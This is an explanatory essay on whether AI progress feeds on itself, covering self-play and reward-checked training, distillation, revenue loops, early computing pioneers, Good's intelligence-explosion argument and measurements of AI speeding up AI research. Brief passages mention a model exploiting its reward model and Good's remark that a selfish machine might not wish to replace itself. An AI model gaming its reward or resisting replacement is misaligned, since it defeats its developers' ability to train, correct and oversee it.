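The gains seem to have slowed, however. The first run went from random play to beating AlphaGo Lee, rated 3,739, in 36 hours, while the second took 40 days to reach a rating of 5,185. Samuel's checkers program, which also learned from self-play, reached a plateau much earlier. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended DeepMind's method to two more games. In all three games, a program can simulate every move perfectly and tell who has won, but for most chatbot requests it can neither perfectly simulate the results of a reply nor tell whether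 the reply succeeded.

### Answers that a program can check

Mathematics and programming are closer to games, because a program can often check the final answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used such checks to train a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The developers started with a language model that had learned to predict text and had it write 16 answers to each of a set of questions in mathematics, coding and logic. A program rewarded the correct answers, and the model also received a reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format.

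The training signal for each answer compares its reward r with the rewards for the other answers to the same question:

A = (r − average reward)/(standard deviation of the rewards).

Suppose answers are scored only on correctness, and 4 of the 16 are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets a signal of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the right answers more likely. If only one is right, its signal rises to +3.87. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the comparison gives no signal, so developers need questions the model can solve only sometimes.

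During this training, the share of problems the model solved on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, without any user rating its answers. The answers also grew longer, and the model increasingly checked and revised its reasoning, though nobody had shown it how.

The checks supplied little information. The run had 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million answers in total. At one bit per answer, the checks supplied at most 0.7 megabytes, roughly the text of one long book. As with Ashby's stoker, the small input released much more, in this case information the developers had already put into the model. They say its original training data included a great deal of mathematics and code, so it could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

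*Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward methods, mentions that random or even incorrect rewards worked as well as correct ones for some models, such as Qwen2.5-Math. Such rewards couldn't have taught the models which answers were right, so training must have brought out an ability they already had. It is unclear how far this applies to DeepSeek's much larger model.

People still contributed to DeepSeek-R1-Zero by writing most of the text it first learned from and many of the questions and known answers. Some of the web pages it learned from also contained answers generated by OpenAI's models, so whatever those models had gained from users could have reached DeepSeek indirectly. AlphaGo Zero is therefore the clearer example. But DeepSeek's experiment shows that a large gain in capability doesn't require new reactions from a product's users.

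### Machines that judge other machines

No simple program can decide whether an essay is good or a reply is helpful. For such requests, DeepSeek replaced human raters with its earlier language model, DeepSeek-V3. The model compared two answers to the same question four times, in random order, and DeepSeek kept the pair only if the average scores were clearly different. The developers collected 66,000 pairs this way and trained a reward model on them. Some of the questions came from users who had agreed to share their data.

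DeepSeek used these preferences in the last 400 steps of training its finished model, R1. The table shows R1-Zero, a later version just before the final stage of reinforcement learning, and R1 itself:

| Test | R1-Zero | Before the final stage | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (a model judges the answers) | 24.7 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (a model judges the answers) | 53.6 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
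| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 77.9 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (competition mathematics) | 88.1 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1444 | 1746 | 2029 |

The final stage raised both preference scores sharply and barely changed the mathematics and science scores. Programming also improved, but the stage included more training on checkable problems, so the preference training may not have caused that gain. The developers kept the preference training short because longer training risked teaching the model to exploit the reward model. A machine's judgments are cheaper than people's, but they are still a proxy.

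The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, describes an agent that uses computers and phones by clicking and typing, and whose attempts at tasks help train its next version. In each cycle, the latest version attempts many tasks, and a checking step sorts the attempts. The next version learns to imitate the good ones, while the worse ones go into an earlier, broader stage of its training. Where no program can check the result, UI-TARS-2 itself scores the attempt from the written history and the last five screenshots.

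Machines help to write the tasks too. For example, one program takes a Wikipedia page, removes the most revealing details and makes the rest vaguer, so that the agent has to work out what the page is about. The developers discard questions that are too easy, so the model keeps getting tasks it can learn from.

Paid annotators still provide data, some by thinking aloud while they use their own computers and others by watching the agent and either accepting its next action or replacing it with a better one. After the first round, however, the model becomes the main source of new data. In the final cycle, reinforcement learning raised the model's success rate on a set of 300 website tasks from 83.7% to 88.2%.

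ByteDance's developers argue that each improved model produces a higher proportion of good attempts, "accelerating capability growth". But a rising proportion doesn't imply accelerating growth. It could rise from 40% to 60%, then 70%, then 75%, with a smaller gain in each cycle. It also can't exceed 100%, so a model that starts at 40% could at most produce two and a half times as many good attempts from the same total. Further growth would have to come from harder tasks or more attempts, and more attempts need more computing power.

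### Computing power and better methods

Developers can improve a model by using more computing power, or by finding methods that need less of it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level falls several-fold each year as methods improve, possibly tenfold or more.

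That estimate is very uncertain, partly because researchers measure different things:

- *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes three estimates of between about 2.8-fold and fourfold a year. One is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.
- Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts the gain at about 1.6-fold a year if the data and the size of the model stay the same.
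- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the cheapest model so far to reach each level of capability. Its much higher figure may therefore include better data and learning from stronger models.

Gains in computing power and in the efficiency of methods multiply each other. If a developer triples its computing power in a year and its methods become three times as efficient, it can train a model that would have needed nine times as much computing power as it had a year earlier. That could produce rapid progress without any help from users.

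But an estimate that assigns half of all progress to methods and half to computing power doesn't imply that users contributed nothing, because they may have contributed to both. Epoch AI suspects that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really better data. Some of that data could be users' conversations, though much of it could equally be cleaner web text or solutions that machines wrote and programs checked. Users also pay for some of the computing power.

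### User growth and capability growth

Users, spending and capability have all grown a great deal since 2023. The capability figures here come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks:

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's weekly users | 100 million (2023) | 1.2 billion (September 2026) | 12-fold |
| Anthropic's yearly spending on computing | $433 million (2023) | almost $40 billion (third quarter of 2026, scaled to a year) | about 92-fold |
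| Best score on the index | 126 (GPT-4, March 2023) | 166 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 40 points |

The spending figures are from Epoch AI's *Publications*, and the latest index score is from Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Since 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year. Percentage comparisons of these scores aren't meaningful, so we can't say that GPT-6 Astra is 32% more capable than GPT-4.

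Users grew twelvefold, or about 3.6 doublings. If that growth caused all of the progress, each doubling added about 11 points. Spending grew 92-fold, or about 6.5 doublings, so if spending caused all of the progress, each doubling added about 6 points. Both explanations fit the data, as would almost anything else that multiplied at a steady rate. Capability may also have caused the growth in users, since people had more reason to try ChatGPT once it could do more.

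The comparison is also loose because the index tracks the best model from any developer, while the user figure covers one product, where many people may not use the best model.

Timing may eventually help separate the explanations. Three more doublings would give ChatGPT 9.6 billion weekly users, more than the world's population, so growth in users has to slow, while growth in spending may not. If the index keeps rising at the same pace after user growth slows, the number of users will look like a weaker cause. This wouldn't be decisive, because each user could be giving the model longer and harder work.

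### Developers with few users

A better test compares developers that have different numbers of users at the same time. Many smaller companies, particularly in China, release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These companies have fewer users than ChatGPT does, and they don't normally see what people do with the downloaded copies. If developers needed a large stream of data from their own users, these companies' models should fall steadily further behind.

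Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models since January by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. The four-month figure counts an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model was significantly better. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months. That fits better with the 8-point gap, because scores rising 14 to 15 points a year take six to seven months to gain 8 points.

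The true gap may be larger, because makers of open models may tune them more heavily to public tests and leading companies may hold back their best models. In one comparison with private tests, *How far behind are open models* concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months as of October 2026. Even a year would be a short delay for companies with so much less user data than the leading ones.

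However, they may have learned from the leaders through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. If OpenAI or Anthropic improved their models with users' data, a newcomer that trains on those models' answers could gain some of that improvement without having millions of users of its own.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also alleges that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic has an interest in the accusation, because it is a competitor and supports restrictions on selling chips to China, which it says distillation undermines. But distillation itself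 is common, and companies openly use it to make smaller versions of their own models.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) offers a weak guess that distillation lets a developer reach similar capabilities with several times less computing power, but expresses doubt that it can fully replace the developer's own reinforcement learning. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, a fairly large one scored 72.6% on AIME, compared with R1's 79.8%, but the smallest scored 28.9%.

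The objection therefore has some merit, but it depends on how much user data improved the leaders' models, and the published experiments with chatbots don't show a large effect on capability. If rivals can get much of the benefit by asking the leader's model questions, that also weakens the idea that a data flywheel protects its owner.

Newcomers' results show that a company can stay within months of the frontier without a huge audience of its own, but not that it could have got there if nobody had ever used a chatbot. Testing that would take an equivalent of AlphaGo Zero, a modern model trained only on text from before ChatGPT, with automatic checks and no answers from other chatbots. The newcomers also haven't overtaken the leaders. According to Epoch AI, US developers have built every model at the frontier since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average.

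### Money as a return path

Users' money may matter more than the information they send back. A developer may learn almost nothing from another routine question, but that user's subscription pays for as much computing power as anyone else's.

OpenAI's finance chief put its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a year) at $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). The newer figures are less certain. Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) and Reuters's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026), whose figure is for the end of July, both rely on unnamed sources. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) also puts Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion.

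If Anthropic's figure is right, its customers were paying about $16 billion a quarter. It spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, so customers' payments alone could have covered that spending, though the company also has other costs, such as salaries.

AI companies also raise money from investors. Reuters, in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), described OpenAI as seeking at least $30 billion. Investors can pay for computers before a product has any customers, so their money doesn't have to come from use. It becomes part of the feedback loop if they invest because use has grown. Large companies such as Google can also pay for AI with profits from advertising.

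OpenAI's revenue grew about 3.3-fold between 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing grows threefold a year. Revenue therefore rose by about 1.1% for each 1% rise in spending (log 3.3/log 3). If computing power caused all the growth in revenue, and revenue caused all the growth in computing power, the loop gain would be roughly 1.1, enough for runaway growth.

Both assumptions are too strong. Better methods, marketing and new products also raise revenue, and investors pay for some of the computers. If each link explains half of the growth, the gain falls to 1.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.27. If each explains a quarter, the gain is about 0.07. Nobody has measured these shares, but even 0.07 is well above the 0.01 that Allcott and colleagues estimated for click data on search engines.

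Revenue also doesn't translate directly into capability. Companies use part of their computing power to serve customers, so a popular product can take chips away from research until its revenue buys more. The computing power left for research has limited returns. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Yet in April 2026, Zhipu's GLM-5.1 scored 149.9 on Epoch AI's index and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 156.2, a difference of about five months' progress. Zhipu wasn't among the companies that Anthropic accused of distillation, although it may still have learned from other developers' models or published methods.

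On this evidence, customers' money probably does more than their data to improve the largest AI companies' models. Extra computing power has a clearer effect on capability than extra ratings, and customers now pay enough to buy a great deal of it. This is a weaker kind of evidence than the search-engine studies provide, because no experiment has given similar developers different revenues and tracked their models.

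Money also does less to speed up AI when every developer spends it at once. One company can buy more chips by outbidding another, but together they can only use the chips that manufacturers produce and the electricity that data centres can get. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, more slowly than spending at either OpenAI or Anthropic. Part of their extra spending may therefore have increased their share of the world's chips, which helps them against rivals more than it speeds up AI as a whole.

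## Tools that help their makers build better tools

Customers' money pays for engineers as well as chips, and engineers with better tools get more done for the same salary. If the machine being improved is one of those tools, it helps its makers improve it further, even if no customer sends anything back. Computing pioneers described this loop in the early 1960s, and decades of work on compilers and computer chips have since tested it.

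### Licklider's working hours

J. C. R. Licklider was a psychologist who later ran the US defence department's computing research programme. In the spring and summer of 1957, he kept track of what he did during the hours he regarded as work. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) reported that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He searched for information, plotted graphs and taught an assistant to plot them. Once, he spent several hours making six sets of measurements comparable, and then needed only a few seconds to learn what he wanted to know.

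He proposed that computers should take over this preparation. People would set the goals, form hypotheses, choose the criteria, judge the results and handle improbable situations that no program covered. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations and draw the graphs.

Licklider's figure implies a ceiling on what such a partnership can gain. Suppose that 85 of every 100 hours go on preparation, and that computers speed up only those hours:

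| Speed of preparation | Hours for the same work | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|
| As in 1957 | 100 | none |
| 10 times as fast | 23.5 | 4.3 times |
| 100 times as fast | 15.9 | 6.3 times |
| Instant | 15 | 6.7 times |

The first tenfold improvement in the computer more than quadruples the person's output. The next raises it by about another 50%. Further improvements add almost nothing, because the person's own 15 hours then take up nearly all the time.

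The ceiling may be too low. Licklider studied only himself, and he admitted that he often chose problems because the clerical work was manageable. With a better computer he would have attempted different problems, and counting the hours saved on the old ones leaves out that benefit.

Licklider also thought that computers were already speeding up research on machine speech recognition. A few years earlier, experts had expected to wait ten or fifteen years for machines that recognised large vocabularies. He wrote that using computers to process speech signals had cut the estimate to perhaps five. He thought real partnership between people and computers would need a vocabulary of about 2,000 words. In 1976, sixteen years later, the Harpy system at Carnegie Mellon University recognised about 1,000, in sentences with a restricted grammar. Computers probably did speed up the research, but much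 less than he expected.

Licklider did not expect the partnership to last forever. He conceded that machines alone might eventually do most thinking, and cited an Air Force study group that estimated machines could not do much of military significance on their own before 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred.

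### Engelbart's bootstrapping

Licklider divided the work between person and computer. Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory Licklider's programme later helped to fund, wanted to redesign the whole system of person and computer. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) described that system as a trained person with three kinds of aid: language, including the concepts a person thinks with; artefacts, including computers; and methods.

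Douglas Engelbart at first rejected Ashby's term "intelligence amplifier" because he wasn't trying to make people more intelligent. He later accepted it, reasoning that the whole system shows more intelligence than the person could alone.

To find out how tools affect thought, Engelbart tied a pencil to a brick and wrote with it. He wrote more slowly and less precisely, had to write larger when he hurried, and tired his hand when he wrote a passage twice. If people had only ever had pencils like this, he argued, they would have kept fewer records and written out fewer long calculations and arguments, so their language and ways of thinking would have developed differently. The experiment shows only that a bad tool slows writing. The effect on language and thought is a plausible conjecture, and it doesn't follow that a tool better than a pencil would help thought as much as the brick would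 harm it.

Engelbart expected people and tools to change together. In a fictional scene in his report, researchers find English too ambiguous for their computer, so they invent a more precise written language. The computer can then check their arguments for inconsistencies. It also adds labels to help the researchers, who had earlier added labels to help it navigate their notes. Someone who bought the same computer and kept the old working habits would miss much of the gain. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *Historic Firsts* stresses that technology was not the main focus of his research.

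Engelbart's strategy, which he later called bootstrapping, was for a laboratory to pursue the quickest gains first and use them to pursue the next. He therefore recommended starting with tools for computer programmers. Programs are easy for a computer to process, and few other complex solutions are as easy to test. Most importantly, his own researchers wrote programs, so a better programming tool would speed up their work on the next one, an effect he called positive feedback.

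Engelbart's report also describes an architect who designs a building on a screen. A tool that doubled architects' output would be valuable but would not speed up the laboratory's own work, whereas one that made the laboratory's programmers 10% faster would shorten every later project. If ten such tools each added another 10%, the programmers would end up 2.6 times as fast. Engelbart had no data on whether the tenth tool would add as much as the first.

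### What the laboratory achieved

Doug Engelbart's Augmentation Research Center, at the Stanford Research Institute in California, built a computer system called NLS and demonstrated it live in San Francisco in 1968. The computer scientist Charles Irby recalls in *Doug Engelbart Introduction by Charles Irby* being "completely blown away". The economist Robin Hanson's blog post *Friendly Teams* credits the team with pioneering graphical interfaces and networked computers, and with introducing the mouse, videoconferencing, email and the web. Including the web is generous, because NLS had links between documents but the web came two decades later.

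The researchers wrote their own programs and reports on NLS, so the loop existed, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of whether it sped up their work. They did measure individual tools. In 1967 William English, Engelbart and Melvyn Berman timed people as they selected text on a screen with different devices, and found that experienced users were fastest and most accurate with the mouse. But selecting text is a small part of designing a new system. To measure the loop, the laboratory could have set similar programming tasks every year and had some people do them on the old system and others on the new. Its inventions alone don't show that the loop sped up the work, because the laboratory's talented people and government money could also explain them.

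*Friendly Teams* asks whether this was the ideal case for a small team to pull ahead of everyone else by improving its own tools. If so, the outcome counts against very strong compounding. The team was years ahead in 1968, but in the 1970s its funding shrank and several members left for Xerox's nearby research centre. Its ideas continued to improve computers, but mostly through other people's work.

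### Compilers

A compiler is a program that translates other programs from a language people can read into the computer's own instructions. Licklider regarded FORTRAN, which IBM released in 1957, as a great stride. That year, John Backus and his colleagues at IBM described a programmer who spent four hours writing a job as 47 FORTRAN statements. The compiler turned these into about 1,000 instructions, which might have taken three days to code by hand. This was a single example that the developers chose themselves.

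Compiler writers could also benefit from their own tools. In 1962 Timothy Hart and Michael Levin at MIT wrote a compiler for the language Lisp in Lisp itself, and then used it to compile itself. Repeating this step brings no further gain, because a compiler can make a program faster but isn't meant to change what the program does. When the program is itself a compiler, what it does includes how well it optimises other programs. Developers of GCC, a widely used free compiler, build it by compiling it with an older compiler, using the result to compile it again, and using that second version to compile it a third time. The second and third versions should be identical, and a difference between them is a sign of an error.

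To improve a compiler, somebody has to think of a better way to translate code. In 1998 Todd Proebsting of Microsoft Research estimated, half in jest, that 36 years of such ideas had made programs about four times as fast, or doubled their speed every 18 years. Compilers saved programmers, including compiler writers, a great deal of time, but this feedback did not make compilers themselves improve rapidly.

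### Chips designed with the help of chips

The loop in chip design is longer. Engineers use computers to design new chips, which go into the next computers. In the early 1970s, engineers drew by hand the layout of the Intel 4004, a processor with 2,300 transistors. If each person drew 100 transistors per working day, a chip with a billion of them would keep 40,000 people busy for a year. Design software made such chips practical. Engineers now describe what a circuit should do, and programs choose the components, arrange them and simulate the result before anyone manufactures it.

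Even so, chips grew faster than engineers' ability to design them. In the 1990s the American industry consortium SEMATECH estimated that the number of transistors on a chip was rising by 58% a year, while the number one designer could handle was rising by 21%. At those rates, after ten years a chip would have about 97 times as many transistors and a designer could handle 6.7 times as many, so a team that designed every part from scratch would have to be about 14 times as large. Companies avoided part of this increase by reusing old designs. Faster computers alone couldn't close the gap, because simulating twice as many transistors takes at least twice as much computation, so a computer twice as fast would at best keep the waiting time the same.

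Research on chips as a whole followed a similar pattern. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared progress with research effort from 1971 to 2014. The number of transistors that fit on a chip doubled about every two years, but the effort behind each doubling rose 18-fold. They measured effort as companies' research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers, so it includes work on manufacturing as well as circuit design.

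These figures show that better tools weren't enough to keep up the pace with a constant number of researchers. They don't isolate the effect of design software, without which the required effort would surely have risen much more. Sales of better chips helped pay for the extra researchers, so the feedback loop was partly financial.

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, considered what would happen if machines could do the whole job. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at all intellectual activities. The philosopher David Chalmers quotes the argument in full and analyses it (Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls its key step the amplification premise). Set out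 in steps, it runs:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity.
3. It could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. If each new machine does the same, an "intelligence explosion" will follow.

The word "every" in the second step removes the person from the loop. Licklider kept goals, hypotheses and judgment for people, and Engelbart's system always had a person at its centre. Good's machine is better than people at those tasks too, so the 15 hours that limited Licklider's partnership can also shrink. A machine that did 95% of chip design very well but needed a person for the rest would not meet the definition.

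The definition doesn't fully support the fourth step, because a machine that can design its successor may not do so. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had already noted that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself, and suggested letting it enlarge itself instead. The improvements must also be large enough, because with a loop gain below 1, each generation would gain less than the last and progress would level off.

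In 1962, Good guessed that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive in 1978. In his 1965 article, as quoted by organism.earth, he wrote that one would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the timing, but that doesn't settle what would follow if such a machine existed.

### If each improvement is harder than the last

In a note added to Good's 1962 essay, an editor objected that some scientific problems might hold up even a very good artificial intelligence for a long time. The history of chips helps quantify this objection. The effort needed to double chip density rose 18-fold over 43 years, a period of about 21 doublings, so each doubling took roughly 14% more work than the last.

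But people did the work of improving chips, and they don't think twice as fast when chips improve. Chalmers describes a "speed explosion", in which machines design the chips they run on. If each doubling of speed takes two years of work at the machines' original speed, the first takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit within four years. If each doubling also requires 14% more work than the last, it takes 57% as long as the one before, and the total rises to about 4.7 years. Diminishing returns of that size would hardly matter, because the machines' speed doubles each time while the work grows by only 14%.

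Physical limits would stop the series at some point, as Chalmers accepts, though he doubts that human thought is anywhere near them. A more immediate difficulty is that the calculation lets everything speed up. Designers may think faster, but they still have to build factories and wait for experiments. Suppose that a tenth of the original work always proceeds at its old speed and also grows by 14% with each doubling:

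| Doubling | Years needed if all the work speeds up | Years needed if a tenth doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2nd | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 4th | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 6th | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 11th | 0.01 | 0.8 |

In the last column, progress becomes four times as fast and then slows down again, because the slow tenth of the work now takes up nearly all the time. The first ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take about eight years, compared with twenty at the old pace. So a loop that falls well short of Good's explosion could still change a great deal. How far it falls short depends mostly on the share of the work that machines can't speed up.

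## Whether AI now speeds up its own development

AI models now write much of the code at the companies that develop them. This speeds up AI development only if AI makes programming faster, faster programming makes research faster, and faster research produces better models sooner. Those models can then help more in the next round. Several independent teams have measured AI's effect on programming, but most of the evidence about its effect on research comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, and no outsider has checked their figures.

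### Timing programmers with and without AI

In one trial, AI slowed programmers down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR study in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had known for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI, usually the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

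Expressed for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the results were:

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The confidence interval on the measured time runs from 102 to 139 minutes. Even though the developers had just done the work, they thought AI had helped. Their mistake matters because much of the later evidence relies on people's own estimates.

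Random assignment makes the comparison fair for the tasks that developers submitted, but the developers chose which tasks to submit. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one developer wrote that they had held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI.

This problem was worse in a second experiment, which METR began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The ten developers who returned from the first study took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out zero effect.

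By then, many developers refused to do half of their work without AI. Others were probably discouraged by the pay, which was $50 an hour instead of $150. Between 30% and 50% of participants admitted withholding some tasks, and one finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. People who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

An invented example shows how much withheld tasks can distort the result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts six of them to nine hours each and the other four to two hours each. If she withholds those four from the experiment, it measures a time saving of 10%, while the saving across all ten tasks is 38%.

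METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, but calls its data very weak evidence of the true size of the speed-up. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated speed-ups between 5% and 25%, depending on the tasks and developers.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

Workplace records can cover many more people over a longer time than randomized trials, though nobody assigns the AI at random. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, and merging it puts the change into effect.

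The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To find out how much of this increase came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they began using it, and accounted for company-wide trends using colleagues whose habits had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output by 46% by April 2026. Other methods gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, though these methods tend to understate an effect that grows over time.

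Developers produced about 12% more when they started to use AI, and the gain rose as they used it more. The rise may have come from learning to use the tools, but the models also improved during those months, and the data can't separate these two explanations.

People don't seem to have met the target by splitting one change into several small ones, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. The gain was 44% in repositories created since 2022 but only 12%, and possibly zero, in older ones. This difference may help explain the slowdown Becker and colleagues found, because their developers worked on mature projects.

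The extra code also added to reviewers' work. Pull requests across the company tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share reviewed by a person other than the author fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not reverse merged changes more often, which is mildly reassuring, but a count of reversals misses faults that nobody has noticed yet. The company also did not limit spending on AI tools, and He and colleagues regard its gain as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

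### From written code to finished software

Review became a bottleneck because AI had sped up only part of the work. If a share s of the work becomes k times as fast and the rest stays the same, a job that took 1 unit of time now takes (1 − s) + s/k, so

overall speed-up = 1/((1 − s) + s/k).

If 80% of a job becomes 10 times as fast (s = 0.8, k = 10), the job takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the old time, so it is about 3.6 times as fast overall. Even if that 80% took no time, the speed-up would be only fivefold. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and Licklider's estimate of his own working hours implies the same kind of limit.

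The s in this formula is a share of working time, which may be very different from AI's share of the code. Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week and spends 12 of them writing code. If AI writes 80% of the code, she saves 9.6 hours and gets through her work 1.3 times as fast. If she then needs four extra hours to check what it wrote, the figure falls to 1.16. AI may also write code that nobody would otherwise have written, which raises its share of the code without saving any time. But it may speed up tasks that produce little code, such as finding out why a program crashed.

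The gap between writing code and finishing software also appears on a large scale. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combines data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with records of their AI use. It matches AI users with similar developers and compares their activity after the users adopted three generations of tools. Coding activity, measured in saved changes, rose by 40% with tools that complete a line, 140% with interactive agents and 180% with agents that work on their own.

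The 180% increase in coding led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan. In four app marketplaces, the researchers found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. Total use matters less for AI research, because a tool that a laboratory builds for itself can be valuable even if nobody else uses it.

Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, they work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, while a very high value means that either will do. For an elasticity of 0.25 and equal weights at the start (the weights are an assumption made here for illustration), the standard formula for output is

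Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where A is AI effort and H is human effort, both starting at 1. If A rises by 180%, to 2.8, while H stays at 1, output rises by 24%. If A becomes infinite, output rises by 26%. More AI effort then adds almost nothing until people do more as well, or until AI can do the part that had needed people.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

The companies' own figures show much faster change:

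| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: merged code that Claude wrote | low single digits (before February 2025) | over 80% (May 2026) |
| Anthropic: lines merged per engineer per day | 1 (2024, as the baseline) | 8 (second quarter of 2026) |
| Anthropic: AI research and development that Claude "leads" | under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| OpenAI: agents' working time per unit of human working time | below 1 (before June 2026) | 3.1 (mid-August 2026) |

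The first two rows come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, which says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a poll that March, the median of 130 research employees estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. By the bottleneck formula, AI would have to make five sixths of their work ten times as fast to produce a fourfold gain. The company found the estimate plausible but probably somewhat high. Such estimates can be unreliable, since the developers in Becker's study were wrong even about whether AI sped them up.

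The third row uses a scale from 0, for no AI involvement, to 5, for work that AI does without human involvement. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic rated its work using internal records such as Slack messages, and put more than 90% of it at level 3 or above and none at level 5.

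These levels describe who does the work, so the same index can go with different overall speeds. Suppose AI makes the 26% of the work it leads ten times as fast, doubles the speed of the next 64%, and leaves the last 10% unchanged. The work as a whole then becomes 2.2 times as fast. If the 64% becomes only 1.2 times as fast, perhaps because people spend a long time giving directions, the whole becomes only 1.5 times as fast.

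The last row comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). By mid-August, the median member of its research organisation used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay. But 3.1 agent-workdays aren't the same as 3.1 extra researchers, since agents may repeat each other's work or spend a day on something useless. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

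OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company expects overall progress to rise more slowly than its measures of activity.

Outsiders can check very little of this. In January 2026, *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, said that evidence on the automation of AI research depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. Anthropic has since promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

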